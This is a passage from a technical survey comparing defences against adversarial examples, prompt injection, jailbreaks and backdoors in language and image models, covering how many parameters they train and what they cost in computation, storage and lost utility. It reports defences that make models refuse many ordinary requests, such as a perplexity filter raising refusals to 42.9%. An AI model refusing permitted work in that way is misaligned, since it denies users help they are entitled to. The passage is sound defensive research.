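Chen and colleagues also trained the tokens at the end of the input instead of the start. On Llama3.1-8B, five tokens at the start gave a win rate (the measure of utility) of 28.53%, close to the undefended model's 29.07%. At the end, one token gave 10.74%, five gave 5.08% and twenty gave 14.56%. The tokens at the end stopped every attack, but the model lost much of its utility. In a language model of this kind, each token can draw only on earlier ones, so tokens at the start can influence how the model processes everything after them. Chen and colleagues suspect that this gives tokens at the start more control over the output.

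The training objective affects how many parameters a defence needs. SecAlign's loss, which also penalises the answer to the injection, is harder to learn than StruQ's. The next table gives win rates on Llama3.1-8B for both losses. No attack succeeded in any row with SecAlign's loss.

| Trained part | StruQ's loss | SecAlign's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 soft token | 28.44% | 18.70% |
| 5 soft tokens | 28.53% | 26.83% |
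| 20 soft tokens | 29.00% | 19.61% |
| LoRA adapter | 27.63% | 27.47% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a few tokens have too few parameters to learn the harder objective. The one-token result fits this, since the token lost utility under the same loss that left the adapter's utility intact. But a shortage of parameters cannot explain why twenty tokens did much worse than five. The higher learning rate is a likelier cause. Five tokens came within 0.7 points of an adapter with 1,300 times as many parameters.

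Starting values have a smaller but still visible effect. With one token, 0.48% of attacks succeeded when it started from random values and 7.7% when it started from the vector for a space. With twenty tokens, no attacks succeeded in either case, but the win rate was 29.00% when the tokens started from random values and 25.88% when they started from spaces.

Ji and colleagues found a much larger effect with LoRA adapters for a model that matches images to captions. Their method, AdvLoRA, groups the columns of each original weight matrix into clusters, uses the clusters to set the adapter's two thin matrices, and then adjusts these until their product resembles the original matrix. It also trains one extra number that scales the correction. On attacked images from the MSCOCO collection, an ordinary adapter found the right match 57.7% of the time and AdvLoRA 76.1%, averaged over several search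 depths. Both have 2.8 million trainable parameters. Full fine-tuning, with 223 million, scored 73.7%.

The ordinary adapter is a doubtful baseline here. It scored 58.4% when trained on unaltered images, so adversarial training did not improve its score and may have failed to converge. On another image collection, Flickr30K, AdvLoRA's lead was only two points. The attacks were also mild, with three steps and a change of at most 1/255 per pixel.

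### Choosing which weights to train

Wang and colleagues tested most directly whether the choice of parameters matters more than their number. Their sparse method, SAFT, trains a few of the existing weights and freezes the rest.

SAFT picks them by gradient saliency, the average size of a weight's gradient on attacked images, measured in one preliminary pass over the training set. In the notation used earlier for adversarial training, the score of weight θᵢ is

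$$s_i = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left|\frac{\partial L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

The program ranks the weights in the attention and feed-forward matrices by this score and marks the top few per cent. It then runs ordinary adversarial training but sets the gradient of every unmarked weight to zero, so only the marked weights change. The marks stay the same throughout training.

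The idea came from studying full adversarial training of ViT-B on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Wang and colleagues added up each weight's gradients over the run and found that 5% of the weights accounted for 67.7% of the total. That share was 62% to 64% on two harder image sets, and 43% for ResNet-50, an older network design.

Wang and colleagues also set weights to zero in the fully trained network and tested it again without further training, because a weight can have large gradients without mattering to the finished model. They measured robust accuracy as accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

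| Weights set to zero | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.04% | 43.60% |
| Random 5% | 81.83% | 39.48% |
| Highest-saliency 5% | 29.82% | 3.70% |
| Random 10% | 66.46% | 32.18% |
| Highest-saliency 10% | 24.35% | 4.75% |

Removing the high-saliency weights removes most of the model's robustness, but also most of its ability to classify ordinary images, which explains part of the fall in robust accuracy. The intact model still classifies correctly under attack about 51% of the images it normally gets right, and the damaged model about 12%, so robustness falls more than ordinary accuracy. Still, these weights are important to the network generally. The test also measures what a trained network relies on, not what a defender has to train.

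Wang and colleagues tested the second point by comparing SAFT with rank-32 LoRA and full adversarial training on three image classifiers. AutoAttack, in the last column, is the stronger test.

| Model | Method | Trained weights | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Full | 85.2 million | 85.04% | 43.60% | 41.16% |
| ViT-B | LoRA | 4.7 million | 79.51% | 41.58% | 38.63% |
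| ViT-B | SAFT | 3.1 million | 82.55% | 44.41% | 41.61% |
| ViT-S | Full | 21.4 million | 83.09% | 42.60% | 40.53% |
| ViT-S | LoRA | 1.1 million | 75.57% | 38.50% | 34.97% |
| ViT-S | SAFT | 0.8 million | 78.13% | 41.49% | 38.47% |
| Swin-B | Full | 85.9 million | 72.00% | 39.03% | 35.92% |
| Swin-B | LoRA | 5.9 million | 67.29% | 33.38% | 29.85% |
| Swin-B | SAFT | 4.1 million | 67.37% | 37.05% | 33.20% |

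SAFT beats LoRA on every model while training about a third fewer parameters. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, LoRA's robust accuracy on ViT-B was only 6.7%, compared with 18.0% for SAFT and 18.6% for full training. Wang and colleagues conclude that the changes needed for robustness are sparse (confined to a few weights) and not low-rank. That may be too strong, because they seem to have used one learning rate for all the methods, and Ji and colleagues' results suggest that an adapter of the same rank can do much better from a different starting point.

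The comparison with full training is closer. On ViT-B, SAFT leads by 0.3 to 1.1 points depending on the attack, but a second training run might reverse that lead, and SAFT's clean accuracy is 2.5 points lower. On the other two models, SAFT trails by one to three points. The result also depends on the training objective. Under MART, a loss that gives extra weight to misclassified images, full training leads by 3.5 to 4.7 points.

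The controls are the most informative part of the study. Wang and colleagues trained ViT-B four times with the same number of trainable weights, schedule and random seed, changing only the rule for choosing which weights to train.

| Rule for picking 5% of the weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52.32% | 11.92% |
| Largest weights | 38.32% | 22.18% |
| Largest gradients on clean images | 54.33% | 25.36% |
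| Largest gradients on attacked images | 82.55% | 44.41% |

Another experiment varied the number of weights while keeping SAFT's rule for choosing them. Robust accuracy was 43.71% with 1% of the weights picked, 43.88% with 3%, 44.41% with 5% and 44.71% with 7%. Picking seven times as many weights therefore raised robust accuracy by one percentage point, whereas changing which weights were picked, at a fixed count, changed it by 32 points.

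Some of those 32 points may come from the learning rate, as with the soft tokens. Wang and colleagues trained with stochastic gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. If 5% of the weights account for 67.7% of the gradient, each of them has on average about 13 times the gradient of a randomly picked weight and moves proportionally further in each step. The random selection might have done better at a higher learning rate, but the gap was large. Training the weights with large gradients on clean images also did much worse than SAFT, although 31% of those weights were in SAFT's selection too.

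The selection does not depend much on the attack used to make it. Wang and colleagues repeated it with four attacks, and any two of the resulting sets shared 83% to 92% of their weights. The set of weights with the largest gradients changes more during training. By the tenth of forty epochs, only 56% of them were among those selected at the start. SAFT still works, which fits the finding that 1% of the weights is nearly enough.

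Wang and colleagues suggest that training few weights can beat training all of them because it reduces overfitting to the attacks seen in training. LoRA's results offer some support, since its robust accuracy was two points below full training on the CIFAR-10 test set but two points above it on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of similar pictures. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, report a related pattern for language models with little training data, where adversarial training helped adapters and similar methods more than it helped full fine-tuning. However, their tests used typos and swapped words rather than a deliberate attacker.

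### Corrections that cover too few tokens

A small correction can also fail because it acts in too few places. LAT-ReFT trains a correction that adjusts a classifier's internal vectors at one layer. He and colleagues prove that, for this method, correcting only the last token's vector is not sufficient in general, even though the classifier computes its output from that token's vector.

Suppose the attacker has altered the last k tokens of a text of length T. At the corrected layer, each altered token t has a vector that differs from its clean value by Δₜ. The correction repairs the last vector and leaves the others as they are. In the next layer, the last token gathers information from earlier tokens through attention, and some of the damage returns by that route. If o_T is an attention head's output at the last token in a clean run, and ô_T is its output after the attack and the correction,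 then

$$\|\hat{o}_T - o_T\| \;\ge\; \Big\|\sum_{t=T-k+1}^{T-1} \alpha_{T,t}\, W_V\, \Delta_t\Big\| - E_{\text{attn}} - E_T$$

α_{T,t} is the share of attention that the last token gives to token t, and W_V is the matrix that computes what it reads from there. The sum is the leaked damage. E_T allows for an imperfect repair of the last token, and E_attn for the attack's effect on the attention shares themselves.

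The inequality is informative only if the sum is larger than the two terms subtracted from it. He et al. give a sufficient condition for when all the Δₜ point the same way, along a unit vector u. Let γ be the length of W_V u times the smallest attention share that the last token gives to any altered token, and let κ be a bound on how far the attack can distort the output by shifting attention. If γ exceeds κ, the error grows in proportion to the size of the attack, even when the correction restores the last token perfectly. Since κ comes from worst-case constants, it may well exceed γ in a real model, in which case the theorem gives no guarantee.

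A second theorem covers a correction applied to every token in a window at the end of the text. If the window contains all the altered tokens, and the correction brings each vector to within ε of its clean value, the error in the next layer is at most ε times a constant that grows with the length of the window. The theorem does not show that training will find such a correction.

The experiments agree with the theory. On film reviews with Pythia-1.4B, widening the window from one token to twenty lowered GCG's success rate from 61% to 26% and left clean accuracy unchanged. The number of trainable parameters stayed at about 262,000, so the choice of tokens matters independently of the count, as does the choice of layer. The window's protection is local, though. When He and colleagues put the attacker's tokens 90% of the way through the review, the correction lowered the success rate from 58%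 to 34%. With the tokens at the beginning, where the attack was weak anyway, the rate fell only from 26% to 24%.

He et al. varied the rank of the correction on Llama-3.1-8B and kept everything else fixed. Increasing the number of trainable parameters also helped this defence, although it did not help SAFT.

| Rank | Trainable parameters | Clean accuracy | GCG attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
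| 4 | 32,772 | 98% | 94% |
| 16 | 131,088 | 97% | 87% |
| 32 | 262,176 | 98% | 56% |
| 64 | 524,352 | 98% | 15% |

With no defence, GCG succeeded 97% of the time, so a rank-4 correction is practically useless. The rate was still falling steeply at rank 64, the highest rank He and colleagues tested. Ji and colleagues, by contrast, saw almost no effect when they varied the rank of AdvLoRA. Their adapters act on many matrices throughout the model and have millions of parameters even at a low rank. He and colleagues' correction acts at one layer, where the rank limits the number of directions in which it can move a vector. A defence can evidently be too small, but the threshold varies between methods and can't be detected from ordinary accuracy.

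### Intrinsic dimension

How few trained parameters a task needs is an older question than these defences. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, proposed measuring the number directly. Their method fixes a network's D starting weights θ₀ and a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, then trains only a list φ of d numbers:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P\varphi$$

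Researchers restrict training to d random directions in weight space, so every weight can change, but not independently of the others. They repeat the training with increasing values of d until it succeeds, and the smallest d that succeeds is the intrinsic dimension of the task.

Li and colleagues illustrate intrinsic dimension with a problem that has 1,000 variables and ten conditions. The first hundred variables must add up to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on. A solution can move in 990 directions without breaking any condition, which leaves an intrinsic dimension of ten. Training in random subspaces began to succeed when the subspace had ten dimensions.

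Real tasks have no such sharp threshold, so Li and colleagues counted a run as successful if it reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training. A network with 199,210 weights for recognising handwritten digits needed about 750 trained numbers to do so. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) reached the 90% mark on a paraphrase-recognition task by training only 200 numbers for the language model RoBERTa (*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*).

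Such results make the small counts of soft tokens and attention gates less surprising. They also show that the count may be a poor measure of the computation that training requires. To find the gradient for φ, the program normally computes the gradient for all D weights and multiplies it by the transpose of P. For the digit network, a dense P has 149 million entries. None of them counts as trainable, and the program doesn't have to store them because it can regenerate them from a random seed.

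Well-chosen directions lower the number further than random ones. *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021) took them from the path that a network's weights follow during ordinary training. This reduced the dimension needed by a factor of ten and gave almost the accuracy of normal training. SAFT's preliminary pass has a similar purpose, but it selects individual weights rather than directions. Random-subspace training does not identify a subset of weights, as *Measuring trainable degrees of freedom in materials graph neural networks* (2026) points out.

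Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, define intrinsic dimension exactly, as the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional plane meets the set of solutions with probability one. They prove that a smaller set of solutions cannot have a lower intrinsic dimension than a larger set that contains it. In adversarial training, weights that classify every training image correctly under all permitted alterations also classify the unaltered images correctly, so the robust solutions are a subset of the ordinary ones. Robustness therefore needs at least as many random directions as ordinary accuracy does, though the proof does not establish how many more, if any. The strict definition is hard to apply because it gives the full number of weights whenever the solutions all lie within a bounded region, so Araya and colleagues recommend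 versions with some tolerance.

Nobody appears to have measured the intrinsic dimension of an adversarial defence in this sense. Several papers on robustness use similar terms for something else:

- *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (2024) measures the dimension of the activations in each layer, to decide where in the network to generate attacks.
- *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) compares the features of two image classifiers. Capturing 95% of their variation took 12 directions after ordinary training and 143 after adversarial training.
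- *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) measures the set of images that a network assigns to a class, and finds that this set has fewer dimensions in more robust networks.

All three describe inputs or activations, and none implies a number of weights to train. Wang and colleagues' random selection is closer, but it freezes 95% of the weights, whereas training in a random subspace changes them all together. A proper measurement would repeat Li and colleagues' procedure with adversarial training. It would also need a stricter threshold than 90%, because an attacker can target the remaining failures.

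### Trained parameters and total model size

Theories of robust interpolation concern how large a network must be to fit its training data exactly while its output changes only slowly as the input changes. They generally consider networks trained from scratch, in which every weight is trainable. When a defence is attached to a frozen model, only some of the weights are trained, so a requirement on network size, like the one Mądry and colleagues found, need not apply to the trained part. Such a defence also does not have to fit a whole dataset from scratch.

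Wang and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 44.41% by training 3.1 million weights of the larger ViT-B, and 42.60% by training all 21.4 million weights of the smaller ViT-S. The ViT-B defence did better with a seventh as many trained parameters, in a network four times the size. Pulfer and colleagues' ten Robustness Tokens likewise protected large frozen models better than small ones, though only against attackers who ignored the tokens.

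Outside security, the number of parameters that need training, called the intrinsic dimension, grows slowly with model size or even shrinks. Li and colleagues measured twenty digit classifiers whose sizes differed by a factor of 24 and found that their intrinsic dimensions differed by a factor of only 1.33. Nearly every added weight only gave the solutions another direction in which to vary. Aghajanyan and colleagues found that larger language models tend to have a lower intrinsic dimension after the same number of pretraining steps. If defences behave the same way, a low trained count may depend heavily on the size and quality of the frozen model, and training the same number of parameters could fail on a weaker one.

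## Costs that appear once the defence is in use

A provider trains a defence once but runs it on every protected query. The number of trainable parameters is a poor guide to how much computation this takes, since some of the defences that need the most computation per query have no trainable parameters. It is a much better guide to the size of the file to be stored and sent.

### Defences that train nothing

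Many defences against jailbreaks require no training by the company that deploys them. Some add a warning to the prompt. Others ask a model to paraphrase the user's request first, in the hope that rewording it will stop the attack. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the request, changes random characters in each and compares the model's answers. LlamaGuard is a separate language model that checks conversations for harmful content. Meta has already trained its billions of parameters, so a developer who downloads it doesn't need to train any.

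*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures the side effects of 11 jailbreak defences on six small open models. It measures runtime overhead on ordinary requests from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. The table gives averages for some of the defences on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Defence | Input tokens | Output tokens | Latency | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
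| None | 67 | 504 | 12.5 s | 3,005 J |
| Warning in the prompt | 108 | 455 | 11.3 s | 2,768 J |
| Paraphrasing | 183 | 568 | 14.1 s | 3,421 J |
| Analysing the user's intention first | 579 | 634 | 16.4 s | 3,868 J |
| LlamaGuard | 789 | 502 | 12.4 s | 2,988 J |
| SmoothLLM | 404 | 3,016 | 75.2 s | 17,883 J |

SmoothLLM multiplied every figure by between 5.8 and 6.3 on all six models, as one would expect if the model wrote six complete answers to each request. Generating the answers in parallel would shorten the wait, but a customer who pays by the token would still pay for all six.

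LlamaGuard multiplied the number of input tokens by almost 12 without increasing latency or energy. A language model processes its input in parallel but generates its answer one token at a time, so 722 more input tokens add only a fraction of a second. For a guard with 7 billion parameters, the size of the original LlamaGuard, processing them still takes about 10 trillion FLOPs, slightly more than the undefended model needs for the whole request and answer.

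Zhang and colleagues warn that SmoothLLM and LlamaGuard can both add substantially to an API bill. A rough estimate from their token counts is that SmoothLLM multiplies the bill by six and LlamaGuard raises it by 27%, assuming that an output token costs five times as much as an input token and that the guard's tokens cost the same as the main model's.

Overheads also vary with the workload. A prompt that tells the model to put safety before helpfulness added no latency on Llama-3.1-8B in these tests. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports an overhead of about 7.5 seconds for the same defence and model when queries were padded with 64 example exchanges. In Niloy and Rahaman's *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), paraphrasing raised the time per query on Mistral-7B from 4.2 to 7.0 seconds, while a warning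 in the prompt caused no measurable delay. That test used only 20 prompts per model, and its timings varied by about a second between runs.

A guard that writes out its reasoning is slower than one that only reads its input. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which unrestricted reasoning raised a guard's latency by 170.7%. Limiting the reasoning to one sentence reduced the increase to 34.9%.

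The range is wider still for agents, which call a model many times per task. *AttriGuard* (2026) found that on AgentDojo, agents protected by small classifiers that filter incoming text took about as long as undefended agents, or less. The paper's own defence, which checks whether the user's request or the untrusted text caused each tool call, took about three times as long as no defence. CaMeL, which isolates the agent's control flow from untrusted data, took ten to a hundred times as long, or more. In *ExpGuard* (2026), which protects an agent's memory of past tasks, a classifier added 0.69 seconds per task, and a language model that audits and rewrites the memory added 24.34 seconds. The language model also used 4,067 extra tokens per task, while the classifier used none.

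### Five tokens, an adapter and a guard on the same query

Trained defences often add very little computation per query. Without a defence, Llama-3.1-8B uses about 16.1 trillion FLOPs to process a query and answer totalling 1,000 tokens, assuming two FLOPs per weight per token. The next table shows what each defence adds.

| Defence | Trainable parameters | Added FLOPs | Added work |
|---|---|---|---|
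| Full fine-tuning | 8.03 billion | 0 | 0% |
| LoRA adapter, merged | 27.3 million | 0 | 0% |
| Linear probe on every layer | 131,073 | 0.26 billion | 0.002% |
| LoRA adapter, kept separate | 27.3 million | 54.5 billion | 0.34% |
| Five soft tokens | 20,480 | 80.3 billion | 0.5% |
| Ready-made guard with 4 billion parameters | 0 | 8 trillion | 50% |
| Six answers instead of one | 0 | 80.3 trillion | 500% |

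Ranking the defences by the computation they add in use nearly reverses their ranking by trainable parameters. A merged adapter and a fully fine-tuned model add none, because training only changed the values of weights the model already uses. Each soft token passes through all eight billion weights, like any other token. Because the five soft tokens always come first, a server can avoid most of this work by processing them once and reusing the result. Later tokens must still attend to five extra positions, which adds less than 0.02%.

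Parameter count predicts how much compute a defence adds when the trained part is separate from the model and uses each of its parameters once per token. The simplest example is a linear probe, which multiplies the model's internal activations by learned weights and sums the results to score how harmful the conversation looks. Each weight adds about two FLOPs per token, as the model's own weights do. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B uses about 377,000 FLOPs per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters.

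Work by Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic also shows how far the cost of guarding a model can fall without reducing the number of trained parameters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an earlier system that used one classifier for requests and another for answers, which added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with a single classifier that reads the request and answer together. It cost 50% more to run than the pair, but testers found serious vulnerabilities half as often.

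A smaller classifier was then added to screen all traffic and pass only suspicious conversations, about 10% of the total, to the larger one. The guard then needed less than a fifth as much computation, although an updated large classifier and better software alone account for about a threefold reduction. In the final version, a probe does the screening and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the guard uses 3.5% of the computation of the original pair. Testers also found serious vulnerabilities least often in this version, at 0.005 per thousand attempts compared with 0.019 for the original pair.

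Small differences in parameter count can be misleading even between similar add-ons. In *MAPE*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) compare networks that clean an image before it reaches a classifier. Their system has 28.0 million parameters but takes 7% longer per image than an older one, HGD, which has 32.4 million. Both figures include a classifier with about 21.3 million parameters, so the new cleaning network is about 40% smaller than HGD's. A network of this kind applies the same weights at many positions in the image, so the amount of computation depends on how often it reuses each weight as well as on how many weights it has.

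### Storage and serving

File size is proportional to the number of trained parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the five soft tokens for Llama-3.1-8B take up 41 KB, the LoRA adapter 55 MB and the fully fine-tuned model 16 GB. For Llama-3.3-70B, Shilov and colleagues' attention gates take up 92 KB, the SecAlign adapter 698 MB and a complete copy of the model 140 GB.

How easy a defence is to serve depends partly on how many parameters it trains and partly on where they sit. A server usually processes many queries together, because moving the weights through the chip takes a long time and one pass can serve the whole batch. Batching is simplest when all the queries use the same weights. Soft tokens leave the model's weights unchanged and only add five vectors in front of some queries, so the server can process queries with and without them in the same batch, as Chen and colleagues point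 out.

An adapter can be merged into the model's weights or kept separate. Merging it creates a second 16 GB model, so a company that also wants to serve some queries without the defence has to keep both copies in memory and batch their traffic separately. An 80 GB GPU has room for at most four such copies. Keeping the adapter separate takes only another 55 MB, but the serving software must then apply it to some queries in a batch and not to others. This adds only 0.34% to the arithmetic, though small operations of this kind often take longer than their FLOP count would imply. Every fully fine-tuned version is a complete model, so it has to be served in the same way as a merged adapter.

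The gates are about as small as soft tokens but need more software changes, because the server has to label every token and its attention routine has to apply the gates. The method does not work directly with linear attention, a faster design that never computes a separate score for each pair of tokens. However, a developer can switch the gates off for a single query by giving all its tokens the same label.

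### Lost utility

A defence that makes a model less useful can also make it respond faster. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Zhang and colleagues found that having the model analyse the user's intention before answering reduced average latency from 25.2 to 13.4 seconds, but the answers were about half as long, and the model refused 14.2% of ordinary requests outright, up from 1.6%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the prompt that puts safety before helpfulness lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 81% to 8%.

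Dividing the total computation by the number of tasks completed takes lost accuracy into account. SmoothLLM lowered the GSM8K score of Llama-3.1-8B from 81% to 55%. If it also uses six times as much computation on these problems, each correct answer requires about nine times as much as before. The share of unsafe requests that the model accepted fell only from 7.5% to 7.0%. This comparison is somewhat unfair because SmoothLLM was designed to disrupt optimised attack strings, and Zhang and colleagues tested it on plainly worded requests.

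Different tests of utility can also give conflicting results. A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, including many optimised attack strings. It left Llama-3.1-8B's scores on mathematics, health and law questions unchanged, and Zhang and colleagues recommend it for general-purpose assistants. But in their refusal test, it raised the share of ordinary Open Assistant requests refused from 1.6% to 42.9%, which would make an assistant nearly unusable. The filter also lengthened the average answer in the cost test. Blocking so many requests should have shortened it, so the two tests may have used different settings.

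All these figures are calculated as if the defence caused the whole change in a model's performance. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) shows how misleading this assumption can be for defences against backdoors. In a backdoor attack, someone slips altered images into the training data so that the trained model misclassifies any image containing a certain trigger, such as a small patch. The defence is meant to remove the backdoor after training, and papers report how much accuracy the model loses on ordinary images.

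Xu and colleagues run the same defence on a twin, a model trained with the same data, settings and random seed but practically without the poison. (The benchmark software refuses to run with no poisoned images, so the twin gets up to ten.) If Q is accuracy on ordinary images and D(θ) is model θ after the defence, the two losses are

$$c_{\text{reported}} = Q(\theta_{\text{pois}}) - Q(D(\theta_{\text{pois}})), \qquad c_{\text{tare}} = Q(\theta_{\text{twin}}) - Q(D(\theta_{\text{twin}}))$$

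They call the twin's loss the tare, after the container weight that a scale subtracts. The following table gives both losses in percentage points, averaged over eleven training runs, for four defences against BadNets, a standard backdoor attack.

| Defence | Reported cost | Twin's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean images | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| Fine-pruning (removing neurons, then fine-tuning) | −0.22 | 1.05 |
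| SAU (unlearning with adversarial examples) | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU (unlearning a worst-case trigger) | 3.85 | 5.70 |

Fine-pruning slightly improves the accuracy reported for the poisoned model, but it lowers the accuracy of its unattacked twin by about a point. SAU lowers the twin's accuracy by almost twice as much as the poisoned model's. The poisoned models started about two points lower than their twins, and some defences bring a model to roughly the same final accuracy wherever it starts. For those defences, the reported change in accuracy depends heavily on the starting accuracy.

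One cause of low starting accuracy was a configuration error. In BackdoorBench, the benchmark that Xu and colleagues examined, three of the sixteen attacks use a schedule that does not lower the learning rate until epoch 100, when training ends. The resulting models are undertrained, so a defence that includes fine-tuning completes their training and seems to raise accuracy. For WaNet, one of these attacks, three such defences raised the twin's accuracy by 1.84 points on average, but lowered it by 0.78 points when the schedule was corrected. Giving BadNets the faulty schedule turned an average loss of 0.50 points into a gain of 2.08. For two of the 48 published defences that Xu and colleagues checked, a claim of no lost accuracy was based on the affected results.

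Subtracting the twin's accuracy loss does not isolate the loss caused by removing the backdoor. Averaged over seven defences, the reported loss was 2.34 points and the twin's was 1.98, a difference of 0.36. But the two defended models differ in accuracy by 2.42 points. These results differ by the gap in the models' starting accuracy, and Xu and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data how much of that gap is due to removal. They therefore publish the figures side by side without correcting them.

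TARE concerns image classifiers, but its control would also work for defences against prompt injection. Falcon3-7B lost much of its utility when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned all its weights at a learning rate borrowed from earlier work. The control would be a second copy of the model, trained at the same rate on the same requests but without injections, to show whether ordinary fine-tuning causes the same loss. If it did, the loss would be evidence against that learning rate, not against training billions of parameters for security.

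### Who pays, and after how many queries

The provider of a model usually pays to train a defence, while developers pay for the extra computation on every query and users wait longer for answers. Engineers can also shift a cost from one party to another. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) describes running a guard, LlamaGuard, alongside a model that works on encrypted text. The guard reached its decision before the model finished its answer, so it added no delay for users, but it occupied a second GPU.

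Training a defence once is cheaper than running an untrained one after a certain number of queries:

$$n^{*} = \frac{T}{b - a}$$

A trained defence breaks even with an untrained one after T/(b − a) queries, where T is the training time, a is the time the trained defence adds to each query, and b is the time the untrained one adds. In the many-shot study, the slowest training-based defence took 5.5 hours to train. If it adds no time per query and runs on the same hardware, it breaks even with the safety prompt, which adds 7.5 seconds per query, after 2,640 queries. Under the same assumptions, it breaks even with the study's own method, which appends a single safe example to the query and adds only 0.05 seconds, after 396,000 queries.

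If a GPU costs $2 an hour and Llama-3.1-8B costs $0.20 per million input or output tokens, an undefended query of 1,000 tokens costs $0.0002. Chen and colleagues trained their soft tokens in one hour on four GPUs, which would cost $8 at these prices, and the tokens would add $0.000001 to each query.

| Untrained alternative | Added cost per query | Queries before soft tokens are cheaper |
|---|---|---|
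| Warning of 41 tokens | $0.0000082 | 1.1 million |
| Guard costing half as much as the model | $0.0001 | 81,000 |
| Six answers instead of one | $0.001 | 8,000 |

A service with a million queries a day would recover the cost of training in about 12 minutes if the alternative were generating six answers, and in just over a day if it were the warning. The example assumes one training run, and twenty trial runs would multiply the last column by twenty. It also compares only costs, although the soft tokens protect against prompt injection, while repeated sampling and guards such as LlamaGuard mainly target jailbreaks. A warning is a closer substitute, but the one Chen and colleagues tested on Llama-3.1-8B let through 30% of static attacks, compared with 0.5% for the tokens.

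More thorough training takes longer to recover its cost. The strongest recipe of Chen, Peng and colleagues used 16 GPUs for 18 hours, which would cost $576 at the same price per GPU-hour. Their adapter adds no cost per query once it is merged into the model, so its total cost falls below that of generating six answers per query after 576,000 queries, which is less than a day's traffic for the same service.

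The party that would save money by using soft tokens often cannot train them. Training requires gradients from inside the model, which a developer who uses the model only through an API does not have. The provider has these gradients, but if it charges customers for every token, the customers pay the extra cost of a long warning or a repeated answer.
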